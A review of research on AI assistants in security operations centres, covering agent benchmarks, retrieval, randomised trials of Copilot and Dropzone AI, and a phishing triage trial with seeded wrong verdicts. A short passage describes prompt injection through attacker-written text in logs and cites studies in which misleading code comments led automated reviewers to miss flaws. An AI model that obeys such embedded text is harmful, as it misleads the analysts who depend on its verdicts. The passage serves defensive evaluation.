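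On logs from 25 recorded incidents, the system's average recovery time was 13.46 units, 17% lower than the 16.21 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best. The paper's headline figure of 22% matches the comparison with OpenAI's o3. The average rose to 14.68 without retrieval, to about 21 without planning and to about 26 without the special training.

This gain comes from a simulation that measures recovery in actions rather than minutes. An ordinary action counts as one unit and an action with superfluous steps as two. In the paper's worked example, containing an attack takes about a minute and copying disks for evidence takes two hours, yet in the test each would count as one unit. A plan with fewer actions could therefore take longer to carry out.

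Retrieval plays a larger role in *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025), in which teams of five GPT-4o agents played Backdoors & Breaches, a card game for training incident responders. The team has ten turns to uncover four hidden attack stages. On each turn it chooses an investigation method and rolls a 20-sided die. If the method suits one of the stages and the roll is high enough, the team uncovers that stage. After a failed attempt, another agent could search for help in either 125 web pages, more than half from Wikipedia, or 100 invented news stories about incidents.

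Liu and Anwar tested eight types of team, with 30 games for each type and condition. The average win rate was 27% without retrieval, 44% with the web pages and 54% with the stories. Retrieval helped every type of team, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparisons between types are less reliable, since one extra win in 30 games changes a rate by more than three percentage points. Luck within each game limits how much good advice can help. A team that chose a suitable method on every turn, but needed to roll 11 or higher each time, would still lose about one game in six.

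A language model wrote the stories from a template based on the game, and they show investigators using the game's methods to uncover attacks. Liu and Anwar tried to avoid repeating the same combinations of cards, but the stories may still have helped by teaching the agents which methods tend to work in the game. That benefit would not carry over to a SOC. A real archive of past incidents would have to be as relevant and well organised as the stories to help as much.

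There is much less evidence on advice for the first hour of an incident. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) surveyed tools that might help police officers who arrive before any specialist. It also tested the model DeepSeek with five versions of one question, whether to shut down a computer that might have ransomware. Three answers advised shutdown and two advised against it. Sleeba and Nath consider shutdown wrong because it can destroy evidence in memory, including keys that might unlock the files.

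Five published examples cannot establish an error rate, and the model had no documents to search. But the examples show how a small change of wording can reverse advice about actions that an officer cannot easily undo. Sleeba and Nath conclude that retrieval is the most practical option for police. They base this on its modest technical requirements and ease of use, not on a comparison of results.

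### The workflow around the model

Two assistants that use the same model can perform very differently. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a study led from the University of Oslo, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four models a short overview of network activity and an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model then returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain.

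In the second condition, the model first chose from a set of prepared database queries and picked keywords for a text search. Software ran the searches, and the model summarised the results. In a separate call, the model then either gave a verdict or triggered one more round. Each model judged the same half-hour of an attack on a web server 100 times and the same quiet half-hour 100 times. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

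| Model | Attack, no workflow | Attack, workflow | Quiet period, no workflow | Quiet period, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 94 | 14 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 81 | 100 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 95 | 63 | 85 |

Without the workflow, no model recognised the attack. The paper's text describes these verdicts as benign, but its results table shows that about two-thirds were "uncertain", which is a reasonable answer from a model that has not seen the 286 failed logins to one account. Gemma's perfect score on the quiet period means little, because without the workflow it called everything benign. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never cleared the quiet period, so an analyst using it would have to investigate every harmless alert.

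Repeating the same half-hour 100 times measures consistency, not performance across different attacks. The instructions also told the models to look for repeated login failures, which is what this attack produced. Even so, the change from 0% to more than 80% in every model shows that judging an assistant by the name of its model would be misleading.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a harder test, ALERT-BENCH. An assistant receives one alert at a time and must search recorded logs before dismissing it or escalating it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an investigation, all with the older model GPT-4.1. The simplest, a few searches followed by a verdict, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

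Two of the designs had the model review its own work, which made the results worse. In one, the review corrected 25 verdicts but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones. The model mostly reconsidered evidence it already had, so asking an assistant to double-check is a poor substitute for a new search.

The researchers then divided the work between separate calls to the model. One investigates and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third judges the evidence. The judge must apply a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than for escalating it. With the same model, this design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, up from between 8.5% and 14%. In a smaller test, removing the judge raised the number of false alarms from one to nine, while removing the challenger made no clear difference.

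The low miss rate needs a large caveat, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten the new design on both missed attacks and false alarms. The new design missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied activity, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

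Better models have appeared since most of these tests, so the scores may understate what current assistants can do. The newest model that Cadet and colleagues used was GPT-5.2, and the newest in ALERT-BENCH were the open models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. However, newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored only one point higher than GPT-4 on the malware questions and four points lower on the Active Directory attack.

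More recent results from a related task are also uneven. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), three models reviewed systems for security problems. On one version of the test, the discovery rate was 52% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7. On another, it was 71% for Sonnet, 61% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for Opus. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on the first version was statistically significant.

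Newer benchmarks cover incident work more directly. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which evaluates agents on cloud investigations, refers to SecRespond, which tests response after a break-in, and SIR-Bench, which tests the depth of an investigation. A SOC choosing an assistant would learn more from a trial on its own past incidents than from any of these scores, because its logs and harmless activity differ from those in public datasets.

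### Where evidence goes missing

An answer can go wrong at any point between the original event and the analyst's screen. The earliest failures are the hardest to notice because nothing in the answer reveals them.

Sometimes nobody collected the log that would settle the case. When Cadet and colleagues restricted the Fake Authenticator evidence to network alerts, only 40% of the answers were available. The alerts identified the infected address and the malicious servers, but the computer's name, its user and the website that started the infection appeared only in other logs, so no model could have recovered them from the alerts. Sleeba and Nath note that many organisations have no regular policy for keeping logs, and that systems routinely overwrite old ones to save space. The 40% comes from a single case and is not a general rate, because how often missing logs ruin an investigation depends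 on the organisation.

In other cases the record exists but the search misses it. One of Cadet and colleagues' queries returned only the ten most frequent addresses, which left out an eleventh malicious server without warning. In another case, the software cut off the model's input at 20,000 characters. Raising the limit to 60,000 increased Claude's recall from 27% to 98%. Both repairs were simple, but the researchers could tell something was missing because they had the solution, which an analyst with a new incident does not have.

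ALERT-BENCH provides the best measurement of what agents do when their searches find nothing. One of its agents chose each search after seeing the result of the last. This agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The other designs showed the same pattern. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that had found no records.

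An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the query used the wrong name, period or system. In the Leeds incident, an assistant that searched for forwarding rules under the employee's old username would find none and might report that the mailbox was clean. Because most alerts are harmless, treating an empty result as a sign that nothing happened usually leads to the right verdict, which makes the habit hard to notice in everyday use.

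### When the retrieved material misleads

The search can also return a closely matching document that is out of date or meant for another system. Cosine similarity compares only meaning, so a procedure for the company's previous mail system could score as highly as the current one. Official advice can also conflict, so an assistant could quote one source accurately and still contradict another. According to Sleeba and Nath, some public guidance on ransomware recommends immediate shutdown, while other guidance recommends disconnecting the computer from the network first.

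The tests of incident response described so far did not vary the age of the documents, so they don't show how often this failure occurs. The nearest figure comes from ClashEval, an experiment on general questions. Models adopted wrong information from a retrieved text in more than 60% of cases where they would have answered correctly without it, though less often when the error was implausible.

A cited passage may also fail to support the claim. Cadet and colleagues required each model to name the files behind its answer, and Claude cited at least two for 95% of the questions that needed several items. This figure does not measure whether the files support the answers. For example, one of the paper's sample answers states that a particular blocklist rule flagged two outside addresses, and cites a summary of network alerts. The query behind that summary, as the paper prints it, counts rules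 and addresses separately, so the summary does not show which rule flagged which address. The file is real and relevant, but an analyst would have to open the original alerts to confirm the claim.

In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) built a system that writes advice on network attacks and cites official guidance. They scored its reports by how closely the text resembled expert reports, and retrieval improved every score. Similar wording is weak evidence that a citation is correct, and a report could match the expert's version almost perfectly but give the wrong address to block.

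Models can also repeat another tool's mistake. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from an analysis program and had them look for security flaws in computer code. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a safety check was present or missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. True notes improved accuracy by about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

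This resembles automation bias in people, and it is the more dangerous kind of error for a SOC. If antivirus software wrongly reports that a file is clean, a model that accepts the report may help close the case, and the analyst may then take the model's verdict as a second opinion. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate call raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and uncertain. Liu and Gao tested code, so the size of the effect on alerts is unknown.

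Finally, an attacker may have written the retrieved text. Emails, file names and web requests contain words that outsiders chose, and many of them end up in logs. A model may treat such text as reliable evidence or even as an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow does not address it. The rates that Liu and Gao cite come from code review, and they conflict. In one study, misleading text caused automated reviewers to miss 32 of 33 real flaws, while in another, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples.

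### Why a correct citation does not show that the evidence is complete

A citation lets an analyst check a statement against a record, but it does not show whether the answer is complete. To judge that, the analyst would need to know about all the records relevant to the case, including those the assistant never fetched.

On the Active Directory attack, every step GPT-5-mini reported had happened, but it left out 14 of the 26 steps. An analyst who checked each reported step against the logs would have found no errors, and more checking of the same kind would not have revealed the missing steps.

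A second opinion on the same evidence can fail too. In ALERT-BENCH's second scenario, the new design missed one attack alert. The attacker had tried many addresses on a website in quick succession, but the assistant searched only for the one named in the alert. That address appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The investigator, the challenger and the judge all reached the same wrong conclusion from this evidence, which was accurate but left out the attacker's other attempts.

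The same could happen in Leeds. The assistant cites the sign-in from Portugal and the forwarding rule, and the analyst confirms both, ends the sessions, disables the rule and resets the password. If the attacker had also registered a phone for the account's second login check, in a system the assistant did not search, the attacker might still have a way back in even though every citation was correct. The analyst would find the phone only by looking beyond what is in the answer.

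## Randomised trials of speed and accuracy

The technical tests did not involve analysts, so they could not show whether an assistant improves analysts' decisions. To find out, researchers have to give the assistant to some analysts, withhold it from others and compare the results. If they assign it at random, the two groups should be similar on average in skill, experience and motivation. Any difference in results too large to be luck is then probably due to the assistant.

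Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. If the keenest analysts in a SOC are the first to try a new assistant, and they close cases 20% faster than their colleagues, they may have been 20% faster before they started using it. Random assignment removes this problem, but the result still applies only to the people, tasks and product version in the trial.

### Microsoft's Security Copilot trials

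The best-known trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the product they tested, Copilot for Security, ran on GPT-4. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft white paper, reports trials with 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals over the following winter. The professionals came from a staffing agency that supplies analysts to large companies, including Microsoft, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience.

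Participants logged in to a version of Defender, Microsoft's software for investigating attacks, that contained two simulated incidents. In one, ransomware spread through a network. In the other, a criminal used a stolen mailbox for payment fraud and created inbox rules, much as in the Leeds incident. Half of the participants also had Copilot. Everyone wrote a summary of an incident and answered multiple-choice questions on three other tasks: what the attacker's scripts did, what had happened in the incident, and how to respond.

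The table shows how participants with Copilot compared with those without it. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Professionals: accuracy | Professionals: time | Novices: accuracy | Novices: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 12% higher | 10% less* | 34% higher | 22% less |
| Incident report | 1% lower* | 20.5% less | 25% higher | 17% less |
| Guided response | 1% higher* | 26% more | 43% higher | 19% less* |
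| Incident summary | 49% more key facts | 46% less | 80% more key facts | 28.5% less* |
| Overall | 7% higher | 23% less | 35% higher | 26% less |

The overall accuracy figures cover only the three multiple-choice tasks. Professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 with Copilot and 9.07 without it, and script analysis accounts for essentially all of the gain. Adding up the averages for the three tasks gives a smaller difference, 0.43 points instead of 0.67. Edelman and colleagues excluded people who scored worse than random guessing, which would explain the discrepancy if they did so separately for each task. Such exclusions can also hide harm, because they remove anyone whom Copilot misled badly enough to score below chance.

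### Why the response task took professionals longer

Guided response is the task closest to advice on what to do during an incident. Copilot made professionals 26% slower at it and no more accurate.

Edelman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to slow loading. Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, and this was by far the shortest task, so a fixed delay affected it most. They don't report how many minutes the task took, so the share of the slowdown caused by loading is uncertain. One 20-second delay would explain all of it if unassisted professionals needed only about 76 seconds, but about a quarter of it if they needed five minutes.

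The rest could be time spent checking Copilot's advice. A professional who already knows how to respond has to read the advice, compare it with their own plan and resolve any disagreement. Microsoft could fix the loading time, but professionals would still need time to check the advice.

### How the researchers adjusted time for accuracy

The times in the table are adjusted, because a person who guesses finishes early and a raw comparison would reward that. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, explain the method. They fit a straight line to the results of the group without Copilot,

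time = α + β × accuracy

and use it to estimate how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. The saving is this estimate minus the Copilot group's actual time.

In an invented example, people without the assistant score 9 points in 60 minutes, and people with it score 10 points in 50 minutes. If each extra point goes with four extra minutes, the first group would have needed an estimated 64 minutes to score 10. The adjusted saving is therefore 14 minutes (22%), compared with a raw saving of 10 minutes (17%).

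The adjustment hardly changed the result for professionals in the Security Copilot trial, who were 22% faster before it and 23% faster after it. It made a large difference for novices. Those without Copilot finished only five minutes later on average, but many of them had given up and guessed or left questions blank. The 26% saving is therefore based on an estimate of how long they would have taken to reach a score that most of them probably never reached. That estimate assumes that more time would have produced more right answers, which is doubtful for a novice who can't read the attacker's script at all.

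Bono and Xu's own trial of 181 freelance IT administrators shows how the assumption can fail. Copilot users were 34.5% more accurate and 29.8% faster overall, but they took 25% longer on multiple-choice questions. Among people without Copilot, those who took longer on these questions tended to score lower.

### A summary grader that ignored false claims

The largest time saving for professionals, 46%, came from writing summaries, the task with the weakest measure of quality. Security experts listed 15 key facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model counted how many appeared in each summary. Professionals included 6.95 of these facts on average with Copilot and 4.67 without it.

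Participants could paste in Copilot's summary. Edelman and colleagues did not instruct the grading model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would get the same content score as one with only the seven true facts. The fastest way to do well was to paste the text without checking it. The adjustment for accuracy then counted the extra facts as more time saved, which raised the measured saving from 39% to 46%.

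The score also seems to depend on how much people chose to write. Without Copilot, novices included 5.89 key facts, more than professionals did, although the novices knew far less about security.

### Novices and professionals

Copilot improved novices' accuracy by 35% and professionals' by 7%. Edelman and colleagues did not find this surprising, because professionals have less room to improve. They cite a study of management consultants in which AI raised the performance of the weaker half by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Bono and Xu also estimated larger accuracy gains for less experienced administrators, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

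Novices with Copilot scored an average of 9.67, above the 9.07 of professionals working alone, but the trial is poor evidence that a beginner with an assistant can replace an experienced analyst. The trial randomised access to Copilot within each group, but the novices and the professionals took part at different times and came from different places. The questions also told participants what to investigate. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched Copilot's features, and that real work also involves "figuring out what needs figuring out".

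Novices with Copilot scored 3.87 out of 5 on guided response, while professionals with Copilot scored only 2.97. The novices may have followed Copilot's advice while the professionals overruled it. Since the advice was apparently good, overruling it would be a case of disuse. The questions or the exclusions may also have differed between the two groups, and Edelman and colleagues do not discuss the gap. If the novices did simply follow the advice, their high score is weak evidence of how they would do when the advice was bad.

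The size of the novices' gain also depends on how the researchers processed the data. Edelman's slides, *Selected Copilot Experiments* (2024), report a gain of 44% on the multiple-choice questions and 151% on the content of the summaries, compared with 35% and 80% in the white paper. The researchers changed their exclusion rules and the grading questions after an earlier draft of the white paper, which probably explains the difference.

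*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* mistakenly attributes the 7% accuracy gain and the 46% time saving on summaries to novices. Both were results for the professionals. The economic model in *From Hype to ROI* assumes that assistance saves between 22% and 30% of an analyst's time, taking the lower figure from these trials and the upper from records of live operations. A single percentage in a budget would hide how much the professionals' results varied by task, from 46% faster to 26% slower.

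### Perceived and measured time savings

Novices with Copilot thought that it had saved them 38 minutes on average. The measured difference was five minutes.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that the novices may have been estimating how long they would have needed to do equally good work alone. That explanation is reasonable, given how many people in the other group gave up. It works less well for an office-work trial in Edelman's slides, where people searched for information, caught up on a meeting and wrote a text. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in that trial, but Copilot users thought they had saved 36 minutes when the measured saving was 12. In the trial with IT administrators, the estimated saving was 18 minutes after adjustment for accuracy, but 42% of users believed they had saved more than 30.

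People in all three trials liked the tool, which may have made the work feel shorter. Copilot can also reduce effort more than it reduces time, and people notice effort more easily than minutes. In a SOC, asking analysts how much time an assistant saves them is therefore a poor substitute for timing the work. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the tool saves time on a particular task. In one trial, 97% of the professionals wanted Copilot the next time they did such work, even though it had slowed them down on the response task.

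### The Cloud Security Alliance and Dropzone AI study

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry organisation, covers a newer type of product, Dropzone AI's agent, which investigates alerts by itself and presents its findings. In July and August 2025, the Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to use either Dropzone's agent or two established tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel.

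Each person investigated two simulated alerts that had already passed triage. The first concerned unauthorised access to files in S3, Amazon's online storage service. In the second, failed logins in Entra, Microsoft's account management system, suggested that an attacker was trying stolen passwords. The times below come from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, and the accuracy figures also appear in Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025).

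| | With Dropzone | Without Dropzone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, S3 alert | 58 min | 105 min | 45% less |
| Time, Entra alert | 30 min | 78 min | 61% less |
| Correct conclusion, S3 alert | 97% | 68% | 29 points |
| Correct conclusion, Entra alert | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

A conclusion counted as correct if the participant rightly judged whether the alert needed further action. This measure is closer to a SOC's real decisions than a count of facts in a summary, but it is a yes-or-no question that each participant answered only twice. If both alerts needed action, someone who escalated everything would have scored 100%.

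In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said the assisted group was 22% more accurate in the first scenario and 29% more accurate in the second, but the table gives these figures in the opposite order. The figures are also differences in percentage points. The relative improvements were 43% for the S3 alert and 35% for the Entra alert.

A larger conflict appears in Virtualization Review's trade article *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*. It gives 97% for the assisted group against 86% for the manual group in the first scenario, and 85% against 81% in the second. The assisted group's results match the table, but the manual group's are far higher, and the article gives no separate definition that would explain the difference. Gaps of 11 and 4 points cannot produce the Alliance's headline of 22–29%, so the table's figures are more credible. The choice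 matters because, with about 74 people in each group, chance could easily produce a four-point gap.

The Cloud Security Alliance also scored each investigation for completeness against seven expected steps. Between the first alert and the second, the score fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the assisted group. The Alliance attributes the difference to fatigue, which is plausible because the manual group had worked for an average of 105 minutes before starting the second alert and the assisted group for only 58. But the S3 alert apparently came first for everyone, so the second alert may simply have been harder to document fully. Rajhans dealt with this problem in the experiment on explanation styles by rotating the order of the styles.

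Written detail is even harder to interpret. Participants with Dropzone wrote 7% more about each step in the second investigation, but their conclusions became 14% shorter, which the press release omits. Longer notes may also contain more of the agent's text without the analyst having checked any more.

Confidence was a bad guide to accuracy in this trial. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, yet by the Alliance's figures the manual group reached the wrong conclusion about a third of the time. The ratings therefore cannot show whether the assisted analysts relied on the tool too much, though Virtualization Review takes them as a sign that they did not. 15% of the assisted analysts got the Entra alert wrong. Some may have followed a mistake by the agent, and others may have rejected a correct finding. A SOC would need to know which happened, because the two problems call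 for opposite remedies.

Dropzone had a commercial interest in the result. Dropzone AI states that it commissioned the study, but its press release calls the study independent (Dropzone AI, 2025). The Cloud Security Alliance says that its own analysts handled the data and the interpretation, and that Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on the content or the editing. This is better protection against bias than in Microsoft's trials, where Microsoft researchers tested a Microsoft product, but weaker than in a study that no vendor paid for. The Alliance's statement also does not cover who chose the two scenarios.

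### How far the results carry over to a working SOC

The finding on speed is more believable than the finding on accuracy. Two organisations testing different products found time savings well beyond what chance would produce, and the savings were largest where the assistant could gather and write up information that people would otherwise collect by hand. The exact percentages are much less certain, and several features of the trials probably inflate them.

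One limitation of these trials is the comparison group. Edelman and colleagues point out that their professionals had none of their usual tools, only Defender and, for half of them, Copilot. An experienced analyst in a real SOC has saved queries, scripts and colleagues to ask. Bono and Xu let their IT administrators use any tools they liked, and a quarter of those without Copilot used another AI tool. That share would probably be higher today, so a SOC deciding whether to buy a specialised assistant should compare it with what its analysts already use.

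The tasks were also short and self-contained. In the Alliance's study, two alerts took people about an hour and a half with the agent and three hours without it. Participants didn't have to decide which of several hundred alerts to open, or phone an employee to ask about a trip abroad. They also had no earlier experience of the organisation whose logs they were reading, so they lacked the knowledge that analysts use to recognise benign triggers. That may favour the assistant, since analysts in a real SOC often know things that it doesn't.

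The results may also partly reflect enthusiasm, because participants could see whether they had the new tool, and those who expected it to help may have tried harder. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists this lack of blinding among the weaknesses of the Copilot trial, and notes that nobody outside Microsoft had replicated it.

Some recent experiments fall outside the usual product trials, though they address narrower questions. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues) used 50 real incidents to study whether a language model could write the final summary or help an analyst to write it. The incidents were more realistic than Microsoft's simulation, but only 18 analysts took part, and most of the researchers worked at Google, which builds language models. *You Know Why,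 but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) examines how explainable AI affects trust, workload and performance in security decisions, which is more relevant to validation than a comparison of completion times.

The most serious gap concerns wrong advice. Microsoft and the Alliance published averages over all participants, without separate results for the cases in which the assistant was wrong. As in Skitka's flight simulator, average accuracy can rise while those cases get much worse. Suppose that analysts working alone are right 70% of the time, and that an assistant is right 90% of the time. When it is right, analysts who use it reach the correct answer in 95% of cases. When it is wrong, they do so in only 30%. Their overall accuracy is

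0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

A trial would correctly report that the assistant raised average accuracy by 18.5 points. But on the alerts that the assistant got wrong, accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 30%, assuming those alerts were no harder than the rest. With the same numbers, the assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 62% of the time. If its mistakes were mostly attacks that it judged harmless, a SOC could adopt it after a successful trial and then miss more attacks than before. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which covers 167 analysts and a queue of emails, made it possible to check for this problem.

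## Experiments in which the assistant was sometimes wrong

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft tested an agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Large organisations can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most of the emails are harmless. Bono deliberately gave some analysts wrong verdicts, so the trial shows directly how security professionals respond to bad advice.

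### The phishing triage trial

Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts classified 11 as malicious and 82 as harmless, and the agent had judged all 93 correctly. Bono therefore created errors by giving ten attacks a false benign verdict and five harmless emails a false malicious one, each with an explanation taken from a similar email. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also made sure that no detail in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

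The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, assigned at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) worked without the agent and received the emails in random order.
- The agent group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation. The emails it had flagged as malicious came first.
- The sorted-only group (59 analysts) received the emails in the same order as the agent group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

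All participants classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not change an answer later. Each set contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, plus two seeded errors, one attack labelled benign and one harmless email labelled malicious. The agent group was told beforehand that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were right. These rates matched the sets exactly, whereas few analysts in a real SOC know their assistant's accuracy so precisely.

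Analysts who completed the task in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm.

### How the agent increased attacks found per minute

The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that 12% of the emails are malicious and that the agent is always right. It also assumes that analysts look only at the emails the agent flags, because the real product closes the others by itself.

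The advantage falls to 5.0 times if the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, and to 3.1 times if, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious. Bono notes that 80% is close to what Microsoft has measured on larger samples, so 5.0 is a better estimate than 6.5 for a queue with 12% malicious emails. The agent's perfect score on the original emails is weak evidence that it does better than 80%, because an agent that catches only three-quarters of attacks would still catch all 11 about once in 24 attempts.

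By comparing the agent group with the sorted-only group, Bono estimates that sorting accounts for 83% of the gain and the visible verdicts and explanations for 17%. When 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst working in random order opens about eight emails for every attack, while an analyst with a perfectly sorted queue opens one.

The measure also ignores the attacks that the agent misses. For analysts with the agent, it is

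attacks found per minute = (precision × share of flagged attacks confirmed) / minutes per flagged email

The formula omits recall, so an agent that flagged ten of 100 attacks would score as well as one that flagged all 100, provided neither raised false alarms.

Analysts in the trial classified all 25 emails, so their actual times are for work without the filter. The agent group took about 50 minutes and the control group 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper labels these times as seconds, but 50 seconds would leave two seconds for each email, including opening a folder of files. The agent group spent longer than the control group on each malicious email (2.8 minutes compared with 1.9) and less time on each harmless one (1.8 minutes compared with 2.4).

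Bono takes the extra time on malicious emails as evidence that analysts investigated them instead of accepting the verdict without checking it. But most of these emails came first, so analysts may also have been slower because they were still learning the task. The sorted-only group saw the emails in the same order, so its times could distinguish the two explanations, but Bono reports times only for the other two groups.

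### How analysts responded to wrong verdicts

The table compares how the agent group and the control group classified the same kinds of email. The control group did not see the verdicts.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Agent group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
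| Attack, wrongly cleared | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the assistant wrongly gave a verdict of malicious, analysts accepted it about as often as the control group made the same mistake without help. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp these verdicts. But each analyst saw only one of them, and the groups were so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more.

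The result for wrong benign verdicts is much clearer. About 26 of the 56 analysts who had the agent missed the attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 who did not. These misses are mostly errors of omission.

Average accuracy does not show this. Based on the combined figures in the table, the agent group classified about 83% of the 25 emails correctly and the control group about 68%. Yet both groups found an average of 4.1 of the five attacks, because the agent group missed the wrongly cleared attack more often, which cancelled out its better results on the other four. The agent's benefit was fewer false alarms, about three per analyst instead of seven. An analyst who accepted every verdict from the agent would have been right 92% of the time and found four attacks.

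The 46% may not carry over exactly to live work. The wrongly cleared attack always came after the flagged emails, when analysts may have been tired or expected only harmless messages. The sorted-only group's results could again show how much the order mattered, but the published comparison omits them. The seeded errors also used attacks that the agent had originally recognised. Attacks that fool the agent in practice may be harder for people to spot too, in which case both groups would miss more.

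It is also unclear whether the false explanation misled analysts or they never opened it. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate text file. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations analysts open before they decide, which would help answer this question.

The scoring system made some of the misses reasonable. With four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, Chowdhury and Tanvir's method implies that calling an email malicious is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of being an attack. If five of 100 benign verdicts were wrong, then judging by the control group, an analyst would recognise about four of the five attacks but also suspect about 33 of the 95 harmless emails. An email that looked malicious despite a benign verdict would therefore have about an 11% chance (4 in 37) of being an attack. To maximise the score, the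 analyst should accept the verdict unless the evidence is unusually strong.

At the 9% threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir used, the same analyst should overrule the agent. Some of the apparent automation bias in this trial may therefore be a sensible response to the stated accuracy and the points on offer. A SOC that considers missed attacks more serious than they were in the trial's scoring would have to tell its analysts.

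### Whether to close benign verdicts without review

Bono concludes that people should not review the agent's benign verdicts. Analysts tend to agree with these verdicts, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. He also argues that skipping this review does not reduce protection, because the fall in recall was not statistically significant.

The second argument is weak. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the combined recall is

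0.80 × 0.88 = 70%

The control group's recall was 79%. The agent group had fewer of the less experienced analysts, who did better in this trial, perhaps because they handle reported emails more often. Adjusting for experience reduces the estimated fall from nine points to four. Bono set out to test whether recall would stay within three points of manual work, and both estimates fall outside that margin. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.497, the true change could plausibly be between a fall of about 16 points and a rise of about 8, so the trial was too small to show that the policy is safe.

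The first argument depends on how many attacks a review would catch and how long it would take. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 12% are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent flags 96 of the 120 attacks and 24 harmless emails. It clears the remaining 880 emails, including 24 attacks. The next table applies the trial's error rates and times to those 880 emails.

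| Treatment of the 880 benign verdicts | Attacks still missed | False alarms added | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them without review | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Review them with the verdict visible | 11 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Review them at the control group's rate | 4 | 300 | 35 hours |

Even a biased review would catch 13 of the 24 attacks, but each extra attack caught would take about two hours of work and produce about nine false alarms. Reviewing the 120 flagged emails would take about six hours and confirm about 84 attacks, or one every four minutes. Any SOC short of analysts should therefore start with the flagged emails.

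Whether the other 26 hours are worth spending depends on what a missed email costs. At the earlier illustrative rate of £10 for ten minutes, two hours cost £120, which is small compared with a £20,000 loss if a missed attack leads to one. But many phishing emails cause no loss, and the employee who reported this one was already suspicious. The danger is greater if other employees received the same email, or if the SOC tells the employee who reported it that the email is safe.

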